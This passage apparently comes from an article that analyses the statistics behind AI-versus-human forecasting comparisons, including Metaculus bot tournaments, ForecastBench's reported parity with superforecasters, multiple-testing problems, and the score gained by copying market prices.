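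The choice of bots changes the score by far more than the gap remaining between the top ten bots and the Pros. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, compared with −0.26 for the top ten.

Metaculus warns that rankings of individuals are less reliable than the team result. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in the spring, but only four did in the summer. The ten Pros' average scores in the spring had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, while each score had a standard error of about 3.5. The method used for baseball would give a negative estimate for the variance of skill among the Pros, probably because they answered nearly the same questions. Only a question-by-question comparison could show whether the top Pro was more skilled than the others.

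### Models against a two-year-old human baseline

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In 2025, the superforecasters were ahead of every model. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from them. Tests for a difference from the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41 for the best system, from the company Cassi AI, and values between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

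The human baseline is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, who each made one round of forecasts in July 2024. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the outcomes were known for 57 of their questions from prediction markets and 521 generated from public data. The two sets of questions count equally in the overall score, so luck on one market question affects the score about nine times as much as luck on one data question.

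A reader of an earlier update from the Forecasting Research Institute objected to comparing one model with the median forecast of a crowd. The median is usually more accurate than the individual forecasters, which makes the human baseline harder to beat, though Cassi's system also combines the forecasts of several models.

The models and the superforecasters answered different questions, so luck in the outcomes doesn't cancel out when their scores are compared. For market questions, ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the market price's squared error from the forecaster's. The superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, giving an adjusted score of −0.0173. Cassi's was −0.0220, better by 0.0047. The intervals Dominus calculated imply a standard error of about 0.012 for this difference, so chance alone could easily produce it.

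Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the AI systems were improving while the human baseline stayed the same. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute itself acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. One superforecaster, quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, raised the problem of repeated attempts: "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance."

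Dominus's analysis shows how serious this problem can be. Dominus tested whether any of 527 entries beat the market price on market questions. Tested individually, only Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median clearly did, and neither result held after correcting for the number of tests. Dominus considers the uncorrected results worth reporting because others had singled out both entries beforehand.

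Even a real lead on these questions needs careful interpretation, because the contestants could see a recent market price. Someone who copied that price would have scored 70.9 on the benchmark's 100-point index, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi. The benchmark's own baseline models typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Copying a good price is highly repeatable, so it counts as skill in the statistical sense, although it requires no forecasting ability.

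The institute planned to poll superforecasters again in fall 2026. If people and models answer the same questions, MacKay's bound will apply. If their forecasts typically differ by 0.1, the 250 market questions in a normal round would reduce the standard deviation of the score difference to 0.006 or less. That would be enough to detect a gap of 0.013, but confirming a gap as small as 0.0047 could take about 1,800 questions.
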